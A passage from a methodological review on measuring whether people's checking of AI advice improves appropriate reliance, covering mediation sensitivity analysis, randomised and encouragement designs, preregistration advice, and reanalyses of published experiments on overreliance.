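A confounder of modest strength can produce a $\rho$ of 0.20. Once we account for the warning, suspicion explains about 31% of the remaining variation in checking and 13% of that in decisions. For a single confounder, $\rho$ is the square root of the product of those two shares, and √(0.31 × 0.13) is 0.20.

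For comparison, Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two versions of a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a threat to public order and the other as a matter of free speech. The original researchers had argued that the public-order version made students less tolerant of the rally by making them care more about order. The estimated effect through that concern would change direction only if $\rho$ were below −0.68, although it would stop being statistically significant at about −0.49. Imai and colleagues were worried about confounding by conservatism, but that would probably make $\rho$ positive and so couldn't account for the result.

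With checking, we also have a good idea of the direction of the confounding, and it could mislead us about the effect of checking. Suspicion should make $\rho$ positive for RSR, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking. Suspicious people check more and switch less, so suspicion should make $\rho$ negative for RAIR, which would hide a benefit or make checking look harmful when it isn't. A researcher who has collected suspicion ratings can estimate how much variation they explain, then allow for a somewhat stronger confounder because the ratings contain errors.

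Imai and colleagues designed the analysis for confounders that exist before the treatment, and they say it doesn't handle confounders that the treatment changes. It gives the right answer in the warning example because checking affects nobody there. If checking helped some people more than others, a result that was robust to fixed differences between people could still be due to suspicion created by the warning.

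### Designs that also manipulate the mediator

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose experiments in which the researcher controls the mediator as well as the treatment. In their *parallel design*, the researcher randomly assigns people to one of two experiments. In the first, the researcher randomises only the warning, and people choose whether to check. In the second, the researcher randomises both the warning and whether people check. The researcher then subtracts the warning's direct effect in the second experiment from its total effect in the first.

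This gives the right answer in the warning example. The total effect of the warning is 8 points. When a lottery decides who checks, RSR is 62% with the warning and 54% without it, whether or not people check. The direct effect is therefore also 8 points, and the indirect effect through checking is zero.

The subtraction depends on two further assumptions. The first is that people decide the same way after a check the experimenter required as after the same check they chose to make. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto discuss an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a region of the brain, and participants couldn't tell whether they were really receiving the pulses. But people who are required to open a web page know that they are, and they may only skim it.

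The warning and the check also must not interact for any person, even if their interaction averages zero. In an example by Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, a population has two types of people whose interactions cancel out. The parallel design would estimate an average effect of zero through the mediator, but the true value is 1, the largest possible for a yes-or-no outcome. The direct effect is -1, so the total effect is zero. A researcher can test whether the interaction averages zero, but not whether it is zero for everyone. Without this assumption, the design can still sometimes show whether the effect through the mediator is positive or negative.

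A *crossover design* puts each person through two rounds. Someone might first see a warning and choose to open two sources. In the next round they see no warning, and the experimenter has them open two sources again. The difference between the rounds is the direct effect of the warning, with checking held constant. This holds only if the first round doesn't affect the second. A person who has just looked up which country has more plant species will remember the answer, so the rounds would need different questions of similar difficulty. Even then, seeing the warning in the first round may leave the person more suspicious in the second.

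The same researchers also describe versions that merely encourage people towards more or less of the mediator, which suits checking better than compulsion.

### Mediation claims in studies of AI

Some published studies of reliance report mediation. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) had 397 people design an ideal partner for two joint tasks, one that called for competence and one for trustworthiness. The AI gave a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or short advice about which qualities mattered for the task. The researchers conclude that explanations and advice made the AI seem more capable, and that this perception mediated the effect on reliance.

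The researchers didn't randomise the mediator, which is an opinion. Someone who is already enthusiastic about AI may both rate the system as capable and follow its suggestions, whichever version they see. The claim is weakest for the task that called for trustworthiness, where the type of support had no direct effect on reliance but the researchers still report mediation. An effect through perceptions can exist without a detectable direct effect, but the evidence for it then rests heavily on path $b$, which the experiment doesn't protect from confounding. The researchers also studied what makes people rely on the AI, not whether they rely on it when it is right.

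*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats effort as the mediator, although its outcome is an exam score rather than reliance on AI. Students whose AI tutor used a policy trained by reinforcement learning did better in the exam, and the paper attributes almost all of the gain to engagement, measured as time spent on questions and number of attempts. It includes a sensitivity analysis, as more studies of AI advice should. But a tutor that makes students more interested could raise both their effort and how much they learn per minute. Interest would then be a confounder affected by the treatment, which the standard sensitivity analysis doesn't cover.

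*Raising the Stakes* (2025) comes closer to checking and reliance. It compares people under raised and low stakes, and uses decision time to predict success on the trials that count toward RAIR and RSR. Raised stakes went with longer decisions, and longer decisions went with a higher RSR. These are the two paths of a mediation analysis, though the study doesn't formally run one. Multiplying them would suggest that raised stakes protect people from wrong advice by making them take more time.

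The other results make the mediation explanation hard to believe. Longer decisions also went with a lower RAIR, so people were slow when they kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants had mostly followed the AI, and people tend to be slow when they do something they usually don't. Median RSR was lower under raised stakes, though not significantly. If the mediation explanation were right, raised stakes would have to increase RSR by making people take longer and reduce it even more in some other way. It's simpler to suppose that the extra time didn't protect anyone from following wrong advice. The link between time and reliance also seemed to differ between high and low stakes, which would violate the assumption of no interaction.

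Time is an especially awkward mediator because an interface can change it directly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people took 1.9 times as long over their second decision when the AI highlighted the important features, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. Much of the extra time must have gone to reading. With every kind of explanation, people also took about 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. In a mediation analysis, $a$ would then mostly reflect the length of the text, and $b$ would partly reflect how conflicted people were.

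Path $a$ can still be useful alone, since random assignment protects it from reverse causation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares several ways of changing a language model's advice, and measures how long people spent on the advice relative to how long they had spent on the question before seeing it. When the advice left its answer implicit, people took nearly twice as long on a numerical estimation task. A simple disclaimer about relying on the model added the least time of any version, yet improved appropriate reliance the most. A treatment that hardly changes effort can't owe much of its benefit to extra effort, however strongly effort correlates with good decisions. The disclaimer might still have led people to spend less time on the model's right answers and more on its wrong ones, which an average over all trials would not show.

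## Assigning checking effort by experiment

When a researcher randomly assigns how much a person checks on each trial, suspicion is about equally common on trials with more checking and trials with less. The researcher can then compare the two groups of trials without measuring suspicion.

### The procedure

Each trial runs in this order:

1. The person answers the question alone, and the program records the answer.
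2. The program shows the AI's advice.
3. The program randomly assigns the trial to more or less checking, for example by requiring the person to open a source or by locking every source.
4. The person submits a final answer.

The researcher then calculates RSR and RAIR separately for each assignment. In the earlier example where a check reveals the right answer 30% of the time, RSR would be about 14 points higher with a required check, and RAIR would be about 13 points higher. If checking had no effect, both differences would be zero, apart from chance variation.

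Researchers should collect a suspicion rating or a provisional answer after the advice and before the assignment, so that the assignment can't influence it. By then the program can also score the person's initial answer and the AI's advice, so it can randomise separately among the trials that count toward RSR and those that count toward RAIR. This keeps the assignments balanced even when few trials are eligible.

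The assignments should come in random order, not in blocks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment on health claims in which people always had an AI's help on the first four test claims and never on the last four. In one group, accuracy was 88.6% with help and 69.2% without it. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the help alone, because people may have been more tired by the end.

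### Why the assignment has to follow the initial answer

RSR counts only trials where the initial answer was right and the AI was wrong. If people already know when they give that answer whether they will be able to check, the assignment can change which trials count.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 1,000 true-or-false trials. People know the answer on 300 of them and keep it 80% of the time. On another 300, they can work out the answer with some thought, and they keep it 40% of the time. Without access to sources, they think the second 300 through, and RSR is (240 + 120)/600, or 60%. If they know that a source is coming, they may skip the thinking and get those 300 wrong at first. Only the 300 easy trials count in that case, and RSR is 240/300, or 80%. RSR has risen by 20 points even though people are no better at resisting wrong advice on any question.

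Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that researchers who select or adjust their data using something the treatment can affect are no longer comparing the groups formed by random assignment. The resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size. They found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals.

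The computer can draw the assignment at any time, provided that the person doesn't learn of it until after the initial answer.

Asking for an initial answer can also affect what people do next. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, lists it among the techniques designers use to make people reflect before accepting a recommendation. This doesn't bias the comparison, because everyone gives an initial answer under both assignments. But the results describe people who have already committed to an answer, who may be more critical than people who simply read what a chatbot says. Leaving out the initial answer would be worse, because there would be no RSR or RAIR to compare. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also requires the person's own prediction, to work out how well someone could do by optimally combining it with the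 AI's advice.

### Randomising the AI's errors

The experimenter also has to decide which questions the AI gets wrong. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI had actually misclassified certain reviews, so its errors were always on those reviews. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think harder about an AI's writing plans, and the AI's errors were always in tasks 2, 4 and 5. People judged those tasks correctly more often than the others, perhaps because the errors were easy to spot or because the tasks themselves were easier.

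Having the AI get the same questions wrong for everyone doesn't bias the effect of checking on either score, because each question still appears both with and without a check. But RSR is then measured on one set of questions, those the AI gets wrong, and RAIR on the rest. If the sources happen to be clearer on the questions the AI gets wrong, checking will seem to help people reject bad advice more than it helps them accept good advice.

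In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by preparing a right and a wrong version of every AI answer. The answers were 15 details from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers asked a language model for "plausible but incorrect answers", then edited them to match the right ones in format and level of detail. For the location of one study, the right answer was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada. A program can then choose at random which version of each answer a participant sees.

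The drawback of placing errors at random is that real AI errors often follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people may be able to recognise systematic errors but can't recognise random ones. Someone who has noticed that an AI is bad at arithmetic, for example, can check its numbers and trust the rest. When errors are random, people have no such pattern to learn, so they may use the advice less well than they would outside the experiment.

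### What each manipulation changes besides checking

| Manipulation | What else it can change |
|---|---|
| Requiring a check | Suspicion, if people take it as a hint; how carefully they read the source |
| Blocking every source | Frustration; trust in an AI that seems to have no evidence; searches outside the experiment |
| Adding a delay or extra clicks | Time to think; irritation |
| Limiting the time for the final answer | How carefully people read the advice and think about the question |
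| Paying more for right answers | Effort on every part of the trial; fear of making a mistake |
| Telling people to be sceptical | Suspicion, directly |

If an experimenter asks or requires participants to check only some of the answers, they may reasonably assume that those answers are wrong. The experimenter can make this less likely by explaining at the start that the answers to check are picked by lottery, though some participants won't believe this.

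People can also open a page without paying attention to it. In *Verification Learning Theory*, a theoretical paper on what people learn from checking an AI's verdicts, Trattner (2026) warns that telling people to check doesn't guarantee that they really will. Trattner recommends measuring engagement separately from whether the answer is right, and describes tasks that people can't complete by copying the AI. In the plant example, the experimenter could ask how many species the page lists for Colombia. The answers would show who had read the page, but the question would also point people to the number they need. The experiment would then measure the effect of a guided check, which could be larger than the effect of an ordinary one.

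Changing how much time or effort a check takes still lets people decide whether to check, so it gives less of a hint. One way to do this is to add a wait, but that also gives people time to think, and *VArify* lists delays among the techniques for prompting reflection. An experimenter could fill the wait with a simple unrelated task, such as counting dots. Another way is to move the source. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people could open the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer instead of following a link. The explanations also mentioned the evidence, which may have encouraged people to use it. To isolate the effect of easier access, a researcher would have to keep the explanations the same and change only where the evidence appears.

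*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier research suggesting that people may rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile. However, a bonus for right answers also rewards thinking longer, as in Johnson's experiment with high and low stakes. Charging for each search, as Schulz and colleagues did in the dots task, affects checking more directly. Paying people to open sources is riskier because they may click only to collect the money.

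Warnings and uncertainty displays are poor ways to vary checking because they also affect what people believe. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people were less confident in their own answers when they saw an uncertainty score for the whole response or for each step. When the interface highlighted uncertain words instead, people agreed with the AI more often. Researchers therefore couldn't attribute a change in decisions in that experiment to checking. Some experiments on warnings, including two that Blanchard and colleagues list, don't record checking at all.

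### Comparing trials as assigned

Some people will ignore a requirement to check. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference in a score between the two assignments, including the trials where people didn't comply.

Dropping the trials where people don't comply brings suspicion back into the comparison. In the example where checking has no effect, suppose the experimenter requires a check on 1,000 trials that count toward RSR. People comply on 90% of the 600 trials with high suspicion and 50% of the 400 with low suspicion. On the 740 trials where they comply, they keep the right answer 438 times, so RSR is 59%. When the experimenter blocks checking, RSR is 54%. The 5-point gap comes entirely from dropping the other 260 trials. If the experimenter includes all 1,000 trials, RSR is 54% under both assignments.

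Irons and colleagues randomly gave people the full article, three relevant passages, or an AI's explanation to help them judge each answer. They excluded a person's data on an article if someone given the full article never opened it, or if someone in the other groups opened the supporting information for fewer than four of the five answers. They also dropped anyone with two or more excluded articles and recruited replacements until each group had 54 people. These exclusions are understandable because the researchers wanted to study how people use such information. But people who skip a long article may differ from people who skip a short explanation, so the final groups may differ in more than what they saw. According to Montgomery and colleagues, about one in four of the political science articles they reviewed excluded cases or selected data in ways that the treatment could have affected.

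### Randomising trials or people

Trial-by-trial assignment works best if a check affects only its own trial. Someone who has to open a source may discover that the AI is often wrong, then reject more of its advice even on trials without a check. RSR would then rise on both kinds of trial, and the difference between them would understate the effect of regular checking.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, analyse the same problem for AI assistance. They separate the immediate effect of first getting assistance from the habituation effect, the further change from having had it on every earlier decision. The two add up to the difference between always and never having assistance. Randomising assistance separately for each decision gives a biased estimate of that total if results steadily improve or worsen as assisted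 decisions accumulate. Only 51 of the 274 trials in their literature review dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

Checking could follow the same pattern. Suppose a person's first required check raises RSR by 12 points, but after twenty checks the person only skims the sources and RSR rises by only 4. The immediate effect is 12 points, the habituation effect is −8, and the total effect is 4. An employer who plans to require checks every day needs to know the total effect.

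Wang and Baiocchi note that if only the total matters, the most efficient design assigns each person to have assistance always or never. To separate the two effects, they propose that other people start or stop having assistance at a random point.

When both designs are used to study checking, people know after the first few trials whether they will have to check, even before they give an initial answer. The assignment can therefore again change which trials count. The researcher can avoid this by collecting all the initial answers in an earlier round, but people may then have forgotten their answers by the time they see the AI's advice.

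### Encouraging people to check

An *encouragement design* randomly makes checking easier or harder but lets people choose whether to check. Suppose that a source takes 15 seconds to open on a random half of the trials and opens at once on the other half. For simplicity, suppose also that people check equally often on trials that count toward RSR and trials that count toward RAIR.

| | With the delay | Without the delay | Difference |
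|---|---|---|---|
| Trials checked | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 |
| RAIR | 0.58 | 0.62 | +0.04 |

The intention-to-treat effects of removing the delay are 6 points on RSR and 4 points on RAIR. To estimate the effect of checking itself, the researcher divides each by the change in checking:

$$\frac{\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0}{\bar C_1-\bar C_0}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the score, $\bar C$ is the share of trials checked, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the trials without and with the delay. The result is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30 for RSR and 0.04/0.20 = 0.20 for RAIR. If the delay matters only because it discourages checking, removing it can raise the score only on the 20% of trials where people check because the delay is gone, so the average gain of 6 points in RSR must come from a gain of 30 points on those trials.

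This table shows one way in which the RSR figures could arise.

| When the person checks | Share of trials | RSR with the delay | RSR without the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the delay | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Only without the delay | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Never | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| All trials | 100% | 50% | 56% |

The researcher can't tell which row a trial belongs to, but the ratio still recovers the 30-point gain in the second row. Comparing checked with unchecked trials would instead give a gap of 42 points with the delay and 52 without it, because people keep right answers more often on the trials they would check anyway.

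The ratio has this meaning only under certain assumptions:

- Chance alone decides which trials have the delay.
- Removing the delay does change how often people check.
- Removing the delay never makes a person less likely to check. Economists call this *monotonicity*. It would fail if, for example, some people checked only because the wait made them wonder what the AI had got wrong.
- The delay affects the final answer only by changing checking. This is the *exclusion restriction*. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls it a strong assumption that researchers must defend case by case.
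- The delay on one trial doesn't affect decisions on other trials.

Even if all of these hold, the estimate covers only the trials on which the delay determines whether people check. Economists call this effect a *local average treatment effect*. People are probably moderately suspicious on such trials, since they check the most doubtful answers despite the delay and leave the least doubtful ones unchecked even without it. The estimate is useful to a designer deciding whether to make sources load faster. It's less useful to an employer who wants to make everyone check everything, because the effect could be quite different on trials that people would never choose to check.

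The ratio also treats checking as a yes-or-no choice. If removing the delay leads people who would check anyway to open more sources, some of the gain in RSR may come from their extra reading, and the ratio will wrongly include that part in the effect of the additional checks. The researcher can measure effort in minutes or sources instead, but an experiment with only two levels of encouragement provides little information about how the benefit changes with effort. According to *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024), estimates can vary widely when effort is continuous and the encouragement has only a few levels.

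Using more levels of delay would help. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a Facebook experiment that used a random number between 0 and 1 to vary how strongly the site encouraged friends to engage with a user's content. A study of checking could similarly draw a random delay between 0 and 30 seconds for each trial.

### The price of a weak encouragement

If people always checked under one assignment and never under the other, a 30-point effect of checking would produce a 30-point difference in RSR. If the assignments change how often people check by only 20 points, the difference in RSR is only 6 points. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in RSR, so the experiment needs about 25 times as many (1/0.20²).

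A standard calculation gives about 44 eligible trials per assignment to detect the 30-point difference and about 1,090 to detect the 6-point difference. It assumes 80% power, a 5% significance level and independent trials. If a quarter of all trials count toward RSR and each person completes 16 trials, the experiment needs about 22 people if everyone complies and 545 if it uses the delay. Detecting the 4-point gain in RAIR would take about 1,225 people.

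A stronger encouragement would save a lot of money. If a longer delay widened the difference in checking to 40 percentage points, the experiment would need only about six times as many trials as it would with full compliance. But a longer delay also gives people more time to think and to get annoyed.

### When the encouragement works through suspicion

The warning from the mediation example violates the exclusion restriction. It raised checking by 12 points and RSR by 8, but only by making people more suspicious. The ratio of the two effects is 0.08/0.12, or 0.67, so a researcher would conclude that checking makes people 67 points more likely to keep a right answer, when it has no effect. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

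When the AI is right, the same warning raises checking by 12 points and lowers RAIR by 8, so the ratio is −0.67. Opposite signs like these are a reason to suspect that the encouragement makes people reject advice in general. In the delay example, both ratios are positive.

The ratio is even more misleading here than the mediation analysis. It attributes all 8 points to checking, rather than 2.5, because it relies on the assumption that the warning affects decisions only through checking.

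Small violations matter too, especially when the encouragement is weak. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any direct effect of the delay by five. Suppose people use the wait to think, and this alone raises RSR by 1 point. Removing the delay then lowers RSR by that point, so the observed gain of 6 points combines a gain of 7 from checking with a loss of 1 from thinking less. The ratio is therefore 0.30 instead of the true effect of 0.35.

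A researcher can test the restriction by giving the encouragement when nobody can check. The warning would still raise RSR by 8 points with every source locked, which would show that it doesn't work through checking. To test a delay, the researcher can instead ask some participants to rate their suspicion after they learn how long the source will take to open but before they open it. If the ratings differ between the assignments, the delay is changing suspicion as well as checking. Similar ratings are reassuring, but they can't rule out other effects of the delay, such as extra time to think.

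### What to preregister and report

Before collecting data, researchers should state when people learn their assignment, how they will measure checking, and which trials they will exclude. Exclusions should depend only on what happens before the assignment, such as failing an attention question at the start.

Researchers who expect no effect should also state the smallest difference that would matter, since a non-significant result doesn't show that checking is useless. Ruling out small effects takes many people. With Trattner's planned outcome, accuracy on 18 later claims, it would take about 530 people per group to show that two groups differ by less than 2 points, and about 2,100 per group to show that they differ by less than 1 point.

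The results should include:

- checking effort under each assignment, separately for the trials that count toward RSR and RAIR, with a measure of whether people read what they opened;
- suspicion under each assignment, from ratings that people gave after learning the assignment and before checking (the researcher can compare these ratings but shouldn't adjust the main result for them);
- RSR and RAIR under each assignment, with confidence intervals and with every assigned trial included;
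- the number of trials in each denominator and the number of people who supplied them;
- the number of trials with each combination of right and wrong initial answers, advice and final answers, so that other researchers can calculate the alternative measures of reliance that Raees and Papangelis compare.

The wording of the conclusion should match what the researcher randomised. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. That wording accurately describes people who chose whether to use the evidence, but it would be inaccurate to say that using the evidence reduced their reliance.

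| What the researcher randomised | What the researcher can write |
|---|---|
| Nothing about checking | "People kept more right answers on the trials they checked." |
| A required check against no check | "Requiring a check raised RSR by 14 points." |
| A delay | "Removing the delay raised RSR by 6 points." |
| A delay, if the assumptions behind the ratio are credible | "When removing the delay led people to check, checking raised their chance of keeping a right answer by about 30 points." |
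| A warning | "The warning raised RSR by 8 points," with no claim that checking was the reason |

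## What experiments that changed checking effort have found

Researchers have tried to make people examine AI advice more carefully by delaying the advice, making evidence easier to use, warning about errors, and telling people to verify. Random assignment ensures that people's suspicion of the AI doesn't determine which treatment they receive. But a treatment can change decisions without changing how much people check, so researchers also need to measure checking.

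### Interrupting quick acceptance

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt people before they can simply accept an AI's suggestion. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in 75% of the meals.

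Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others made people wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or give their own answer first. Each person used two designs, chosen at random.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using a forcing design. Overall accuracy hardly differed (56% and 57%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without a forcing design and 67% with one. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain.

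The share of wrong advice that people followed fell by 16 points, while the share of right advice they followed fell by only about 5, so they may have become better at telling the two apart. But on meals the AI got wrong, people with a forcing design still chose the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who worked without AI.

It's unclear whether the forcing designs made anyone check more. The researchers measured decisions and opinions but not how people used the explanations, and people rated the task as equally demanding with and without a forcing design. Those who found it more demanding did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. Suspicion of the AI produces the same pattern. So would a habit of working out the answer alone, which makes the task feel harder and leads people to reject more advice, both right and wrong.

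The published results can't be converted into RAIR and RSR because only the people who had to answer first gave initial answers. Giving an initial answer was itself the treatment, so later experiments that collect initial answers from everyone also apply a forcing design to their control groups. This may leave other treatments less to improve.

### Making evidence easier to use

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) varied how much work it took to use an explanation. People solved easy, medium or hard mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's path on the maze, while another described the path in writing, so people had to match it to the maze themselves.

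The conclusion in the title fits Huang and colleagues' and Lijo's models of checking, in which people check more when checking is easier. Highlighting a path also doesn't suggest to people that the AI is wrong, as a warning might. Comparisons between mazes of different difficulty are harder to interpret, because a hard maze also makes people less sure of their own answer. Blanchard and colleagues list the experiment's outcome as acceptance of the AI's wrong suggestions and do not list the experiment as examining verification. A change in acceptance alone can't show that people checked.

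Later experiments have also recorded time and clicks, and some have recorded participants' initial answers. Irons and colleagues randomly gave 162 people the full article, three passages or an AI's explanation to use in judging each answer. They recorded time but no initial answers. The AI's answers were right 70% of the time on average, and the last two rows of this table follow from that figure and the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

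| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, but people with the AI explanation missed far more errors. In a signal detection analysis, the groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones ($d'$ was about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanation). But the explanation made people much more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong ($c$ was about −1.2, compared with −0.3 with the article and −0.1 with the passages).

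The explanation changed what people read as well as how long they read. Irons and colleagues instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against those. They told participants that "a different AI will check the answer". A count of clicks would record opening an explanation as a check, but the explanation of a wrong answer often argued for the error.

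The passages are a better test of making evidence easier to get, because they came from the article itself. They saved about 13 seconds per correct judgement with no significant loss of accuracy. But people with the passages rejected more answers of both kinds. The researchers suggest they may have rejected an answer when three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it.

Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple facts, such as where a study took place. But for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .08).

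Everyone had to use some kind of support, so the results compare different kinds of check and can't show how people would have done without one.

### Telling people to verify

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning and recorded checking in detail. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters and picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it hadn't recognised.

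The researchers randomly gave people basic instructions, a warning that the system could make errors and that they should verify its scores, or a reminder that they were legally responsible for the decision. They separately randomised whether the first screen showed one overall score per applicant or three narrower ones. People had to open individual applicants' pages to find the planted errors.

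The warning changed some measures of checking. For the first job, warned people visited an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. Most other measures did not differ significantly. The reminder of responsibility had no detectable effect on checking, even though it told people they had to verify.

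Warned people did not choose significantly better applicants than the control group. On average, they picked 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for the first job, against 4.10 in the control group, and 4.39 against 4.46 for the second. They rated their own decisions more highly, so the warning may have made them more confident but not more accurate.

Across all 93 people, those who visited more detailed pages tended to make better selections, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Kupfer and colleagues recommend warning people about errors to improve decision quality. But they randomised only the instructions and the display. People chose how much to check, so the correlations may arise because more careful or knowledgeable people both check more and choose better.

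The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit from checking. For the first job, warned people visited seven more pages, which should have led them to pick about 0.25 more suitable applicants if the whole correlation were causal. They actually picked 0.29 more. For the second job, the expected gain was about 0.14, but warned people picked 0.07 fewer. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.2, so the results fit both a benefit of the expected size and no benefit.

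Kupfer and colleagues didn't collect initial selections, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. They also report quality as a total for each job, without separating applicants the dashboard scored correctly from those it scored incorrectly. The total therefore wouldn't show whether warned people corrected more of the dashboard's errors but also rejected some of its good recommendations.

### An instruction to be sceptical

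Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, report enough data to calculate both scores. The 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They first classified 216 images alone, then classified the same images between one and ten days later with simulated AI advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end but much less accurate in the middle.

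The researchers told one group that the AI was very good at the task but could still make some errors, and told them to use its advice. They gave a second group the same information but also told them to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They added that some errors might be obvious to humans and that intuition could help with the others.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
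|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 3,044/4,111 = 74.0% | 2,583/3,474 = 74.4% |
| RSR | 1,329/2,038 = 65.2% | 1,181/1,797 = 65.7% |

The best table for repeating this calculation is the one that splits switching by both instruction and advice correctness, because two other tables in the paper appear to have the "yes" and "no" columns for switching reversed.

The instruction therefore made almost no difference to either score. There is only thin evidence for the conclusion in Peters and Scharlau's abstract that it worsened performance. They measured performance by how well people told the two kinds of image apart, and compared each person's results with and without the AI. Right advice helped the sceptical group slightly less, and wrong advice hurt both groups about equally. The overall improvement was 0.85 with the sceptical instruction and 0.89 without it, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Results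 were better with the sceptical instruction in one of the four versions of the experiment, worse in another, and little different in the other two.

As in Johnson's experiment on stakes, the initial answers came from an earlier session, so some apparent switches were probably just new guesses. This adds noise in both groups and would make a small effect of the instruction harder to detect.

Peters and Scharlau didn't measure checking effort, so the instruction may not have changed it. The instruction didn't clearly change suspicion either, since the two groups reported similar levels of trust and distrust. If it changed neither, the experiment can't show whether checking helps.

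People's own distrust was related to their decisions in a way the instruction was not. Those who reported more distrust of the AI gained less from its correct advice (r = −0.26) and lost less from its wrong advice (r = 0.32). They seem to have relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three changes to a language model's advice. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice on each question was good or bad. They left one group's advice unchanged, added a disclaimer for another, highlighted uncertain words for a third, and removed the answer for a fourth, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning.

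The table gives the results for the logic questions, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from the published rates.

| | Time spent on advice | RAIR | RSR as reported | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | – | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | similar | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | longer | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Hidden answer | much longer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | +0.07 |

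Unlike the usual score, the reported RSR includes trials on which the person and the model gave different wrong answers, so keeping a wrong answer can count as a success. Participants began with the right answer on only 36% of the logic trials, so trials with two different wrong answers probably make up more than half of those used to calculate this RSR.

Highlighting and hiding the answer mainly made people less willing to accept advice, though $d'$ also rose. The disclaimer was the only treatment that raised both RAIR and RSR. Neither increase was clearly significant alone (p = .2 and .05, respectively), but the ratio of good to bad switching improved significantly (p = .04). This improvement could be due to chance, because each rate rests on roughly a hundred trials or fewer and the researchers did not correct for testing many comparisons.

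The disclaimer didn't have the same success with the jars. If we count people as relying on the advice when they move more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer lowered RAIR from 80% to 74% and raised RSR from 39% to 47%. Both changes were towards relying less on the model, but neither was significant.

Hiding the answer changed the estimates more. When any movement towards the advice is counted as reliance, RAIR fell from 91% to 67% and RSR rose from 15% to 43%. But $d'$ was about 0.3 with and without the hidden answer, so people hadn't become better at telling good advice from bad. Some of the extra time they spent on the advice must have gone into working out what it recommended. People who gave up on the calculation couldn't easily follow the advice, even when it was good.

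### Which treatments helped with both kinds of advice

This table compares the experiments by how much each treatment changed acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice, in percentage points. The figures are RAIR and RSR only where the researchers collected initial answers.

| Treatment and comparison | Change in effort | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Initial answers |
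|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs, against immediate advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | not recorded | −5 | +16 | in one design |
| Full article, against AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | +20 s | −7 | +33 | no |
| Full article, against passages (Irons and colleagues) | +13 s | +7 | −7 | no |
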